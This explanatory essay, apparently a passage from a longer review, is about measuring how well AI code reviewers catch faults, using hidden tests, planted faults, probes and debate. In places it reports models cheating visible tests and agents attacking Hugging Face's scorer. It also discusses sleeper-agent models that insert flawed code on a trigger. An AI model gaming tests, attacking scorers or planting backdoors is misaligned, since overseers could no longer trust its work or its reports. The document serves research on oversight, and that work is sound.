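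Gaming learned in a small setting can therefore appear in contest-style programming, though much less often than in the original game. The HumanEval prompt closely resembled the training prompt, with the same two files and promise of a reward for passing, which may have helped the gaming carry over. The models were also small. GPT-5 nano's verdicts agreed with human verdicts in 75% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, so the low rates are less certain than the large increases.

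Where a model's habit of cheating comes from matters to anyone who trains an author model for a testbed. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before the first stage of training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never cheated in the number game. Filtering by the visible test had not removed those examples, because they all passed it. The model that Wen and colleagues trained on two simple tests had a similar incentive to cheat.

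### Keeping the hidden answer hidden

All methods that compare visible and hidden results assume that the author model can't reach the hidden tests or the program that scores them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem to have attacked mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

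A testbed therefore has to protect the scorer as well as the hidden tests. An agent that knows how the scorer works might get a pass without seeing those tests. Whether the agent exploited the scorer or saw the hidden tests, its program would pass both the visible and hidden sets, so the experimenter would find no gap between them and label the program correct.

A leak of the hidden tests distorts a reviewer's score just as weak tests do, because the experimenter counts a false alarm when the reviewer rejects an incorrect program that passed the tests.

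The incident does not show how often agents attack a scorer in ordinary coding experiments, and the rates from Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench come from answers that the researchers deliberately left within reach. Both are still reasons to check that hidden tests are secret instead of assuming it. Gabor and colleagues add the hidden tests only after the agent has finished. Experimenters can also run the scorer on a separate machine and log attempts to reach it. They could mix a few impossible tasks in with the ordinary ones and look more closely if an agent passes any of them.

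None of these measures helps if the model learned the answer during training, as some models did with the official fixes for SWE-bench. The model can't have learned tests written after it submitted its code, but it may still remember the fix. Like any other tests, the new ones also need to be checked for being too weak or too strict.

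## Whether planted faults stand in for natural ones

A reviewer's catch rate on planted faults indicates how much they will miss in ordinary use only if they catch natural faults at about the same rate. Software engineers have relied on this assumption since the 1970s and have tested it by comparing planted faults with real ones.

### Error seeding

Error seeding is a way to estimate how many faults a program contains. Someone plants a known number of faults, and a tester who doesn't know which ones they are looks for faults of any kind. The tester's success with the planted faults then serves as a guide to their success with the natural ones:

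estimated natural faults = natural faults found × (planted faults ÷ planted faults found)

Suppose someone plants 20 faults in a program, and a tester finds 15 of them (75%) along with 30 natural faults. If the tester also found 75% of the natural faults, the program had 40 of them, and 10 are still undiscovered.

Now suppose the tester finds natural faults only half as often as planted ones, or 37.5% of the time. The 30 natural faults found are then 37.5% of 80, so 50 remain undiscovered. The tester's results are the same in both cases, so they can't show which is true.

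The idea comes from wildlife research. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, credits the idea of planting errors in programs to an internal memorandum by H. D. Mills. Mills also wrote a 1972 report for IBM on the statistical validation of programs.

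Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for Mills's method. In the example, finding 15 of 20 planted faults is compatible with a true catch rate of about 53% to 89%, which would put the number of natural faults between about 34 and 57. The 80 faults in the second case are well outside this range because the range allows for chance but not for a difference between planted and natural faults.

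### Easy and hard faults

The 1977 report acknowledges that some errors seem easy for anyone to find, while testers consistently miss others. An error may be hard to find because of its position in the program, for example, or because another error hides it. If testers can find only the easier errors, the method estimates only how many of those there are.

The report also considers sorting errors by difficulty. In the example, the tester could be equally good at finding planted and natural faults of the same difficulty:

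| | Planted | Planted faults found | Natural faults found | Estimated natural faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16 | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| Hard | 4 | 1 | 16 | 64 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 30 | 80 |

The totals for the faults found are the same as before, but applying the formula to each row separately gives 80 natural faults instead of 40. The single estimate was too low because most of the planted faults were easy and most of the natural ones were hard. However, the estimate of 64 hard natural faults depends on the tester having found only one of the four hard planted faults. If the tester had found two, the estimate would have been 32.

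M. Hyman suggested a version that needs no planted faults. Two people search the same program independently, and the overlap between their lists replaces the planted faults. If they find s and t faults, with c on both lists, the estimated total number of faults is s × t ÷ c.

This version also goes wrong when some faults are hard for everyone to find. Suppose a program has 40 easy faults that each person finds 90% of the time, and 40 hard ones that each finds 10% of the time. Each person finds about 40 faults, and about 33 appear on both lists. The estimate is just under 50, although the program has 80. Two language models that tend to miss the same errors would produce a similar underestimate.

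### Mutants and real faults

Most research on planted faults uses mutants, which a program creates by making small changes to working code, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than" or deleting a statement. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared about 230,000 mutants with 357 real faults from five Java programs.

To collect real faults, Just and colleagues started with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. They kept a fault only if the program versions before and after the fix could both run, a test failed on the first and passed on the second, and they could separate the fix from unrelated changes. Only 357 candidates met these conditions.

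The researchers then looked at the test that developers had added to expose each fault. They called a real fault "coupled" to a mutant if that test also caught at least one mutant that the older tests had missed, which was true of 73% of the faults. A tester who had improved the older tests until they caught those mutants might therefore have found the real fault too.

The other 95 faults were not coupled to any mutant. Just and colleagues judged that better or additional rules for making mutants could have covered 32 of them, but saw no suitable rule for the other 63. To fix 37 of these, the developers had to change or rewrite an algorithm. Another fault came from multiplying two numbers to check whether either was zero. The check can fail because a computer may round the product of two very small numbers to zero, or lose digits when a product is too large.

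Mutants worked better for ranking sets of tests. Just and colleagues used automatic tools to write 35,141 sets of tests. For 194 of the real faults, some sets caught the fault and others missed it. For 182 of those, the sets that caught the fault also caught significantly more mutants, even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both sets had run.

A set of tests that catches more mutants is therefore likely to catch more real faults, but the study doesn't show that it catches both at the same rate. The study also provides little evidence about reviewers who read code. A test detects a fault only through the program's behaviour, whereas a reader may notice a mutant because the altered line looks odd. The real faults are also a selected group, because developers had already found and fixed all of them.

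Other studies differ on how close the resemblance is. Andrews (2005) found that mutants were similar to real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. If that held in the seeding example, the estimate of 40 would be too high. But according to Just and colleagues, only one program in that study contained real faults, and researchers who repeated the work with a different mutation tool found only a weak correlation for that program.

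*Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites a study by Patterson and colleagues, who concluded that mutants may not be a good substitute for real faults in studies of how to choose which tests to run first. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cautions that the usual rules for making mutants may produce too many simple mistakes in arithmetic or logic and too few faults in algorithms and data structures. This fits the 37 faults in algorithms that no mutant matched.

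*Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults* (Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes a newer line of research that uses machine learning to make planted faults more realistic, so that their code looks like that of real ones. But two faults can look alike and still fail on very different inputs, so an experimenter also has to compare how they behave.

### Planted bugs that were easier to find

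The largest difference between planted and real faults appears in fuzzing, in which a tool called a fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and records which ones crash it. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) warned that the planted bugs in a popular test collection might not resemble bugs in real software. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) tested this with eight fuzzers and more than 80 years of computing time.

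Three of the tested programs contained both planted and natural bugs: the database SQLite, the network tool tcpdump and `file`, a tool that identifies file types. According to the published counts, the fuzzers found 155 of the 204 planted bugs in these programs but none of the 50 natural bugs publicly reported in the same versions. Error seeding would therefore have given an estimate of zero natural bugs.

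Part of this difference came from the set-up. Most of the natural bugs don't reliably cause a crash unless a memory checker is running, and Bundt and colleagues had not turned one on. At least 17 of the tcpdump bugs could occur only if tcpdump ran with options that the experiment didn't use, so the fuzzers could not have found them.

The `file` program allows a fairer comparison. Two of its four known natural bugs could be detected without the memory checker, and the fuzzers missed both, although they found all 72 planted bugs. Bundt and colleagues add that in a later experiment, improved versions of two fuzzers occasionally found natural bugs, three of the four in total, but never more than one in a 24-hour run.

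The location of the planted bugs helps explain the difference. The main planting tool, LAVA, runs a program on a known input and adds bugs along the path it takes. This lets LAVA confirm that each bug can occur, but it also keeps the bugs close to code that is easy to reach. Of the 204 planted bugs, 172 were at most one step from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. A fuzzer had to get through at least two functions outside that code to reach either of the two natural bugs in `file`.

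Backdoored programs may be unrepresentative for a similar reason. The APPS backdoor dataset includes them only for problems where a model succeeded in planting a working backdoor, and these may not be the problems where models make the most mistakes of their own.

It is unclear how far the fuzzing result applies to new code. Developers had fuzzed `file` for years, so they had probably removed the bugs that were easy to find. A program that an author model has just written has not been fuzzed this way, and its natural errors may include many that are easy to find. The errors in plausible-but-wrong patches are more like the bugs left in `file`, since those patches have already passed a set of tests.

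### A probe that worked only on deliberate flaws

Wen and colleagues trained a code model to pass two simple tests per problem. They also asked whether a method that detects deliberate flaws would detect the errors this training had produced. The method was a probe, a simple classifier whose input is a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A probe can therefore detect information that doesn't appear in the finished program.

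They started from a probe by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who had tested it on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. (The trigger here is part of the request to the model, not an input to the finished program.) The probe needs only two training examples:

1. Give the model a short text in which someone asks an AI whether it is helpful and the AI answers no. Record the activations at one of the model's middle layers.
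2. Do the same with a text in which the AI answers yes.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first. The result, d, is a direction in the space of activations.
4. For each program the model writes, record the activations, h, and calculate the score h · d.

The product h · d is large when the activations h point in the same direction as d, the difference between the activations for the two answers. If each text had only two activations, they might be (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 2) for "yes", so d would be (2, −1). A program with activations (4, 1) would then score 4 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 7, and one with activations (1, 3) would score −1.

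Wen and colleagues report that this probe had distinguished the sleeper agent's flawed programs from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. For their own test, they tried to improve the probe by replacing the fixed direction with a small neural network that turns activations into a probability. They tested many settings, including different layers of the model, and reported the best result for each model.

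The improved probe still worked well on the sleeper agent. On the model trained to pass two simple tests, it did little or no better than chance, even though choosing the best of many settings should have favoured it. A developer who had tested the probe only on the sleeper agent would have expected nearly perfect detection.

Wen and colleagues conclude that errors from ordinary training can be fundamentally different from flaws that researchers create on purpose. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent had learned two ways of writing programs and switched between them when it saw the trigger. A probe could detect the switch without any information about the fault itself. The model with ordinary training errors had no such switch, because the same training shaped both its correct and incorrect programs.

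The second model also may not have represented its wrong programs as wrong. Its training rewarded any program that passed the two tests, so the model had no need to track whether the program would fail on other inputs. No probe can read that information if it is missing from the activations, but if it is there in another form, a better probe might succeed where this method failed.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the two models differ in more than whether their flaws were deliberate. It also involved only one small model with ordinary errors. The result applies to detectors that read activations, while a reviewer who reads or runs the code uses different evidence and might do equally well on both kinds of fault.

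The closest evidence on such reviewers comes from the CriticGPT study, where model critics had a smaller advantage over people on natural errors than on inserted bugs.

### The case for planting

Natural faults also have serious drawbacks, starting with their rarity. Suppose 5% of an author model's programs are faulty, and a reviewer catches 60% of the faulty programs and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 programs, the reviewer accepts 20 faulty ones and 855 sound ones. To find those 20, someone has to check all 875 accepted programs with a more reliable method. An experimenter can instead get 50 faulty programs by planting faults in 50 sound ones.

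Natural faults are also hard to collect. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites work by Morovati and colleagues, who could reproduce only 52% of the real deep-learning software faults in existing collections. The reproducible faults may be easier to trigger than the rest.

Any such collection, like the natural errors in the CriticGPT study, contains only faults that someone has found. But an experimenter can plant the kind of fault that people tend to overlook, and will know it is there even if no reviewer finds it.

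Natural faults vary in severity. A sample of 50 might include 45 trivial mistakes and five that would corrupt a customer's data, too few to measure how often a reviewer catches serious faults. An experimenter can instead plant 50 serious faults, or plant the same fault in 50 different programs to see how much the surrounding code affects whether a reviewer catches it.

Some of the faults that concern researchers are deliberate, such as a backdoor that a model tries to put into a program. Unintentional mistakes are a poor substitute for such backdoors. Planted backdoors are closer, even if a model wrote them on instruction.

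Despite their results, Bundt and colleagues argue for improving planted bugs instead of abandoning them. Planted bugs are easy to produce in large numbers, and researchers can count exactly how many a fuzzer has found. With natural bugs, researchers have to work out which of thousands of crashes have the same cause, and the usual methods are unreliable.

### Questions that planted faults can answer

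Experimenters can use planted faults to compare two reviewers on one type of fault, provided the programs contain no clues such as differences in authorship. Both reviewers see the same faults, so a fault that is easier than its natural counterpart is easier for both. Experimenters can also use this design to test whether a critique or a longer time limit helps a reviewer catch faults of that type. A miss proves that the reviewer can overlook such a fault. Guo and colleagues deleted one branch of an official fix and found that a small model rarely noticed the omission without help.

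A comparison across several types of fault is less secure, because the result depends on how many of each type the experimenter plants. In this invented example, reviewer A is better at noticing missing checks and reviewer B is better at noticing wrong algorithms:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, missing checks | 90% | 60% |
| Catch rate, wrong algorithms | 20% | 50% |
| Overall, if 80% of faults are missing checks | 76% | 58% |
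| Overall, if 80% of faults are wrong algorithms | 34% | 52% |

If the experimenter plants mostly missing checks and the author model mostly gets algorithms wrong, the experiment picks the worse reviewer. Reporting a separate catch rate for each type avoids this mistake. Anyone who knows the mix of natural faults can then calculate the overall rate for that mix:

overall catch rate = sum over types of (share of natural faults × catch rate on that type)

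Even a comparison on a single type can mislead if the planted faults share a feature that natural ones lack. Many of the planted bugs in the fuzzing study occurred only when part of the input matched a number written in the program. The fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs in its 24-hour runs without help, but 655 when Bundt and colleagues gave it a list of such numbers. Natural bugs usually don't depend so directly on a single number, so the list would probably help much less with them. Comparing AFL with and without the list on planted bugs alone would lead an experimenter to greatly overestimate the list's value.

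Planted faults alone can't show how many errors a reviewer will miss in use. Estimating that requires knowing how common each type of natural fault is and how often the reviewer catches it, and both have to be measured on natural faults. A small sample helps but leaves a wide margin of error. If a reviewer catches 15 of 40 natural faults, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 53%. The 40 faults should come from a random sample of programs that someone has checked thoroughly, including programs that earlier reviewers accepted. Otherwise, most of them will be easy to notice, and the reviewer will seem to miss fewer errors than they do.

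## Whether a reviewer's success carries over to other authors, larger projects and other fields

A catch rate from a testbed describes how well one reviewer judges programs of a certain size written by a few author models. Anyone relying on that reviewer will also want to know how well it does with other author models, larger projects and work that isn't code. Some measurements exist for other authors, fewer for larger projects and very few for other fields.

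### When the reviewer shares the author's blind spots

If an author model gets 10% of its programs wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of those, as it did in a testbed where other models wrote the code, then 2% of the author's programs will be wrong and accepted. But half of the author's errors might come from mistaken beliefs that the reviewer shares, such as a wrong idea of how a library rounds numbers. If the reviewer catches only 10% of those errors and still catches 80% of the rest, its overall catch rate on this author is 45%, and 5.5% of the author's programs will be wrong and accepted, nearly three times as many.

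Planted faults can hide the blind spots that an author and a reviewer share. A model that plants a fault on request normally knows that the code is wrong, so a reviewer built from the same model can know it too. In ordinary work, both could believe that the faulty code is correct.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports separate results for models checking their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families.

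### Measuring how alike two models' mistakes are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models make the same mistakes and whether this affects their judgments of each other. Simply counting agreements would be misleading, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, they are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, an overlap of 82%. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

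error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their error consistency is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always succeed and fail on the same questions.

The new measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), keeps this formula but calculates the overlap from the probability that each model gives to every option in a multiple-choice question. If one model gives two options 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, their agreement is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. As a result, two models with different wrong answers no longer count as agreeing. The expected agreement comes from the average probability that each model gives to the right option, with the rest spread evenly over the wrong ones.

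Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers by 39 models to 8,707 exam-style questions, without an answer key. The judges saw answers in the models' own words, but the researchers measured similarity and accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Judges tended to accept a larger share of answers from models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84.

Part of this correlation exists because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

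These figures suggest that a reviewer is too lenient with models like itself, but they don't separate the catch rate from the false alarm rate. The control for accuracy is also imperfect, since a model may do better in one question format than the other. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they show only a correlation, and that testing for causation would require making a model less similar without making it worse. None of the questions involved reviewing code.

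They also compared 130 models in five groups of similar accuracy, matching each model only with models from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, choosing a reviewer from a different company will help less as models improve. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

There is little direct evidence on code. Claude Sonnet 5 caught a smaller share of its own backdoors than of older models' backdoors, which fits the same pattern, but the difference was barely above zero. Debsarkar and Nahata also cite a 2026 workshop paper by Lucas Pinto on monitors' failure to transfer between model families.

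Guo and colleagues designed their review procedure on patches by GPT-5.4, and it did about equally well on patches by Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is weak evidence of transfer, because a procedure that rejects most patches will give similar results whoever wrote them. The Gemini set had only 15 acceptable patches, so the share of acceptable Gemini patches that the procedure wrongly rejects could be anywhere from about 38% to 88%.

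### Bugs that break an unstated rule

In three small experiments, the independent researcher Zietsman (2026) looked for errors that a reviewer can't recognise without a specification. Each experiment used five Python functions with one planted bug apiece, and each reviewer read every function five times without a specification. For comparison, Zietsman also ran executable scenarios, which are tests of what a function must do in a given case.

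The scenarios caught all 15 bugs, but this was certain because each scenario targeted a bug whose location was already known. The experiments also don't show how well a model would review code if it could read the specification. They are more useful for showing what the reviewers missed.

The first set contained textbook mistakes, including a leap-year function without the century rule, and Claude caught all five every time. The bugs in the second set broke rules of particular trades, such as how to calculate tax in bands. At first the descriptions inside the functions stated these rules, which gave the reviewer the answer. After Zietsman replaced them with neutral descriptions, Claude caught three of the bugs in all five runs, a fourth in four runs, and the fifth in none. The bug it never caught was in a function that estimates an interest rate between two known ones. The code used a straight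 line, but bond markets conventionally work with logarithms. In all five runs, Claude raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the code correct.

The third experiment used four reviewers. The table shows how many of the five runs caught each bug.

| Subject of the broken rule | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
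| Start of the day in gas trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity charges | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function swapped the required reserves, which are 30 minutes for jets and 45 minutes for piston aircraft. Claude missed the bug in all five runs and stated the swapped values as the official rule each time. An author model with the same belief would probably write the same bug, and Claude would approve it. The experiment can't confirm this, because the bugs were planted.

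Knowing which company made a model was little help in predicting what it would miss. Claude and Codex come from different companies but had identical results, while the two reviewers based on Claude models differed on two of the five functions. All four reviewers missed the rule about diagnosis codes, so no panel of them would have caught it.

Five bugs are far too few to rank the reviewers, and repeated runs on the same function don't add much information. Zietsman deliberately chose obscure rules. The test also included no correct functions, so it couldn't measure how often reviewers flag correct code. Small clues affected the results too. Amazon Q caught the gas-trading bug five times out of five until Zietsman deleted an unused line that hinted at it.

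Zietsman argues that the problem is worst for rules in a company's private documents, since no reviewer could have learned them in training. This is plausible, but a public experiment can only approximate private rules by using obscure published ones.

### More code to review

In *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), one reviewer caught 90% of 143 planted vulnerabilities when it saw only the relevant commits (recorded changes to the code) and 80% of the same vulnerabilities when it saw the full history under review.

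More code also gives a reviewer more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of sound functions, independently of each other. It will flag a sound program of three functions about 3% of the time, but a sound change to 100 functions 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To bring the 63% down to 3%, the reviewer would have to flag only about 0.03% of sound functions, and a threshold that strict would also let more faults through. The false alarm rate on short contest programs is therefore weak evidence of the rate on large changes.

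Extra code can help a reviewer that only has to consult it, not judge it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI built for its coding agent Codex. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole project and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. An experimenter who moves from short programs to large projects therefore has to decide how much code the reviewer must judge and how much it may look up, because the two amounts can affect the result in opposite directions.

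Some faults have no equivalent in a short program. For example, the database passed its tests for separate features but failed when a query combined them. A reviewer's score on short functions doesn't show whether the reviewer would catch such faults.

### What developers can measure in daily use

Companies now run model reviewers on far more code than any experiment has used. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was checking more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, as well as every pull request inside OpenAI. No one has hidden labels for this code, so developers measure what people do with the reviewer's comments.

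According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments lead to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. These figures can't be converted into a catch rate, the share of faulty pull requests that the reviewer catches. Suppose Codex submits 1,000 pull requests, the reviewer makes one comment on each of 360, and every resulting change, about 166 in all, repairs a different faulty pull request. The catch rate is then 83% if 200 of the 1,000 were faulty, but 33% if 500 were. The company's records would be the same in both cases, because nobody has checked the 640 pull requests without a comment.

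OpenAI also chose to let some faults pass. Trębacz and colleagues judge each possible comment by its expected value to the developer:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For example, a correct comment might save 60 minutes, checking any comment might take 10, and a false alarm might waste another 20. Commenting then saves time on average only if the comment has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct, so a reviewer that follows this rule would not report a fault it considers 30% likely. An experimenter could use hidden labels to count the real faults left unreported this way, but a developer who never sees the comments can't.

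Trębacz and colleagues tested how many faults the reviewer catches, using faults that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small computing budget, the new reviewer found a large share of the serious ones. It did better on code written by people than on Codex's code, where its performance fell faster as the budget shrank. But the test can't include faults that both the earlier reviewer and the developers had missed.

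This limitation matters more because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean, direct way to measure whether the reviewer keeps a real advantage over the model that wrote the code. Instead, they compare how often the reviewer raises useful points on code written by Codex and by people, and conclude that it is similarly effective on both. But if both the author and the reviewer miss an error, the reviewer won't comment on it, so the error would not lower the share of comments that developers act on.

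Anthropic's figures for its own reviewer are much better than OpenAI's, but the two companies measure success differently. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. By that measure, a finding that an engineer ignored would count as a success. OpenAI counts a comment as a success only if someone changed the code, so a correct comment about a minor problem may count as a failure. These definitions could explain the entire difference between Anthropic's 99% and OpenAI's figure of about 50%.

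Anthropic also reports that the reviewer finds something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. Larger changes may contain more faults, draw more false alarms, or both. InfoQ (2026) adds that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool. This increase in reviewing activity does not measure how many faults still get through.

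*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compared how often developers adopted 88,011 code changes suggested by AI reviewers and 25,673 suggested by people. Because developers can reject good advice, it also examined 383 AI suggestions that were not adopted to find out why. The study covers only what reviewers said, so it does not measure the problems they missed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies of one widely used dataset of AI-written pull requests reach opposite conclusions about acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents and projects they include.

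The closest measure of missed faults is the number of bugs that developers fix after they accept the code. Trębacz and colleagues report seeing fewer such fixes but give no figure. Better author models could also have caused the decline, and some faults may go unnoticed for years. Thoroughly checking a random sample of pull requests on which the reviewer left no comments would give a better estimate.

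### Why rankings might carry over to other fields

A reviewer that catches 80% of the faults in Python programs won't necessarily catch 80% of the errors in contracts or medical advice. But an oversight method that beats another on code may also beat it elsewhere, and that would be enough to make code useful for choosing between methods.

It is most reasonable to expect a method's success with code to carry over when its advantage comes from something that many fields share. For example, a second model that points out overlooked passages could help someone reading a contract as well as someone reading a program. A method that works better because it gives the reviewer time to run tests may lose its advantage in a field where the reviewer can't run any.

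Bowman and colleagues used two tasks that didn't involve code, one with exam questions and one with long stories, and found that chatting with a model helped people with both. They took this as a sign that researchers can usefully study scalable oversight with current models.

A method's failure on code might be even more informative than its success. If it doesn't help reviewers who can run a program and check its output, it seems unlikely to help where they can't. But this argument assumes that other fields differ from code only in being harder to check, and experiments with debate suggest that they differ in other ways too.

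### The same methods on several kinds of task

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared oversight methods on nine tasks, each a choice between two answers. In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers before a judge, which is usually a weaker model. In consultancy, the experimenters assign a single strong model an answer to argue for, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask it questions. In another condition, the judge answers without help.

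One of the nine tasks involves code. A model wrote 32 Python programs for each school maths problem, and the researchers ran them. They then gave the judge one program that printed the right answer and one that didn't. This is a narrow test of reviewing code, because the programs only solve school maths problems and the judge knows that exactly one of the two is right.

Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy on all nine tasks, so this ranking did carry over. However, consultancy is easy to beat because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) also favours debate, finding that as judges became more capable, telling the truth became a better strategy in debate but not in consultancy. But it used the same collection of school maths problems, so it adds little about transfer between fields.

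The comparison between debate and no help matters more, since a method that doesn't improve on unaided judgment is useless. Whether debate did better than no help depended on the task and the judge. The debaters were always Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Judge | Judge can't see the text the questions are about | Judge sees everything the debaters see |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | No help is better |
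| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | No help is better |

The last column combines the coding task with four tasks on logic, science and general knowledge. Debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read. Reviewing a short program is like the tasks in the last column, while reviewing a project too large to read in full is closer to those in the middle column. Someone who tested debate only on short programs might therefore have wrongly rejected it for tasks with long documents.

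The ranking can also depend on the measure. Kenton and colleagues looked separately at cases where the strong model chose its own answer, as an author model does. Judges in consultancy tended to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong, while judges in debate rejected far more of the wrong answers but also somewhat more of the right ones.

Accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose the strong model is right 84% of the time. With one method, the judge accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 20% of wrong ones. With another, it accepts 88% and rejects 55%. The judge's accuracy is about 83% with both methods, but its catch rate is almost three times as high with the second. Two experiments in different fields could therefore seem to give conflicting results about the best method only because one used accuracy to rank the methods and the other used catch rate.

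A reviewer's own skill may carry over even less well than a method's rank. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the correct solution from several candidates. Training on maths also improved their choices on code, but training on code helped only slightly with maths. The paper partly attributes this to unit tests, which give a less reliable training signal than checks of mathematical answers. Anthropic found a similar limit when it trained models to recognise their own lies, in an experiment reported on its Alignment Science Blog. The models reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie they had trained on, but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

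### What sets code apart

Reviewers can run code, and this is the most obvious difference between code and work in other fields. Official test results helped reviewers of patches far more than unchecked notes did, but someone reviewing a proposed law can't try it in many countries and compare the outcomes with the correct ones.

Faults in code are also often local. A reviewer can point to the line in the leap-year function that lacks the century rule, and adding one condition fixes it. A research plan may be bad because it asks the wrong question, even if every sentence in it is true. Methods that attach comments to particular passages, as CriticGPT does, seem better suited to local faults. This is an inference, since none of these experiments compared local and diffuse faults across fields.

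The most serious objection concerns which tasks a testbed can include. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* points out that someone has to decide what an overseer should aim for. With code, experimenters decide this by counting whatever passes the tests as correct. In many other fields, people disagree about what a good answer is.

Kenton and colleagues found this difference when they read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error. In 6 of the 12 debates about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous, and the losing side's answer was correct under only one reading. A better method of oversight could have helped with the logical errors, but not with questions that have no single right answer.

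*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* suggests replacing right-or-wrong labels with values such as quality ratings, so that experimenters could include more open-ended work. They could then add tasks from law, medicine and history to their testbeds, but someone would still have to supply ratings more reliable than the reviewer's judgment. The testbeds would therefore still leave out tasks that nobody can yet judge well, which are the ones scalable oversight is ultimately meant for.
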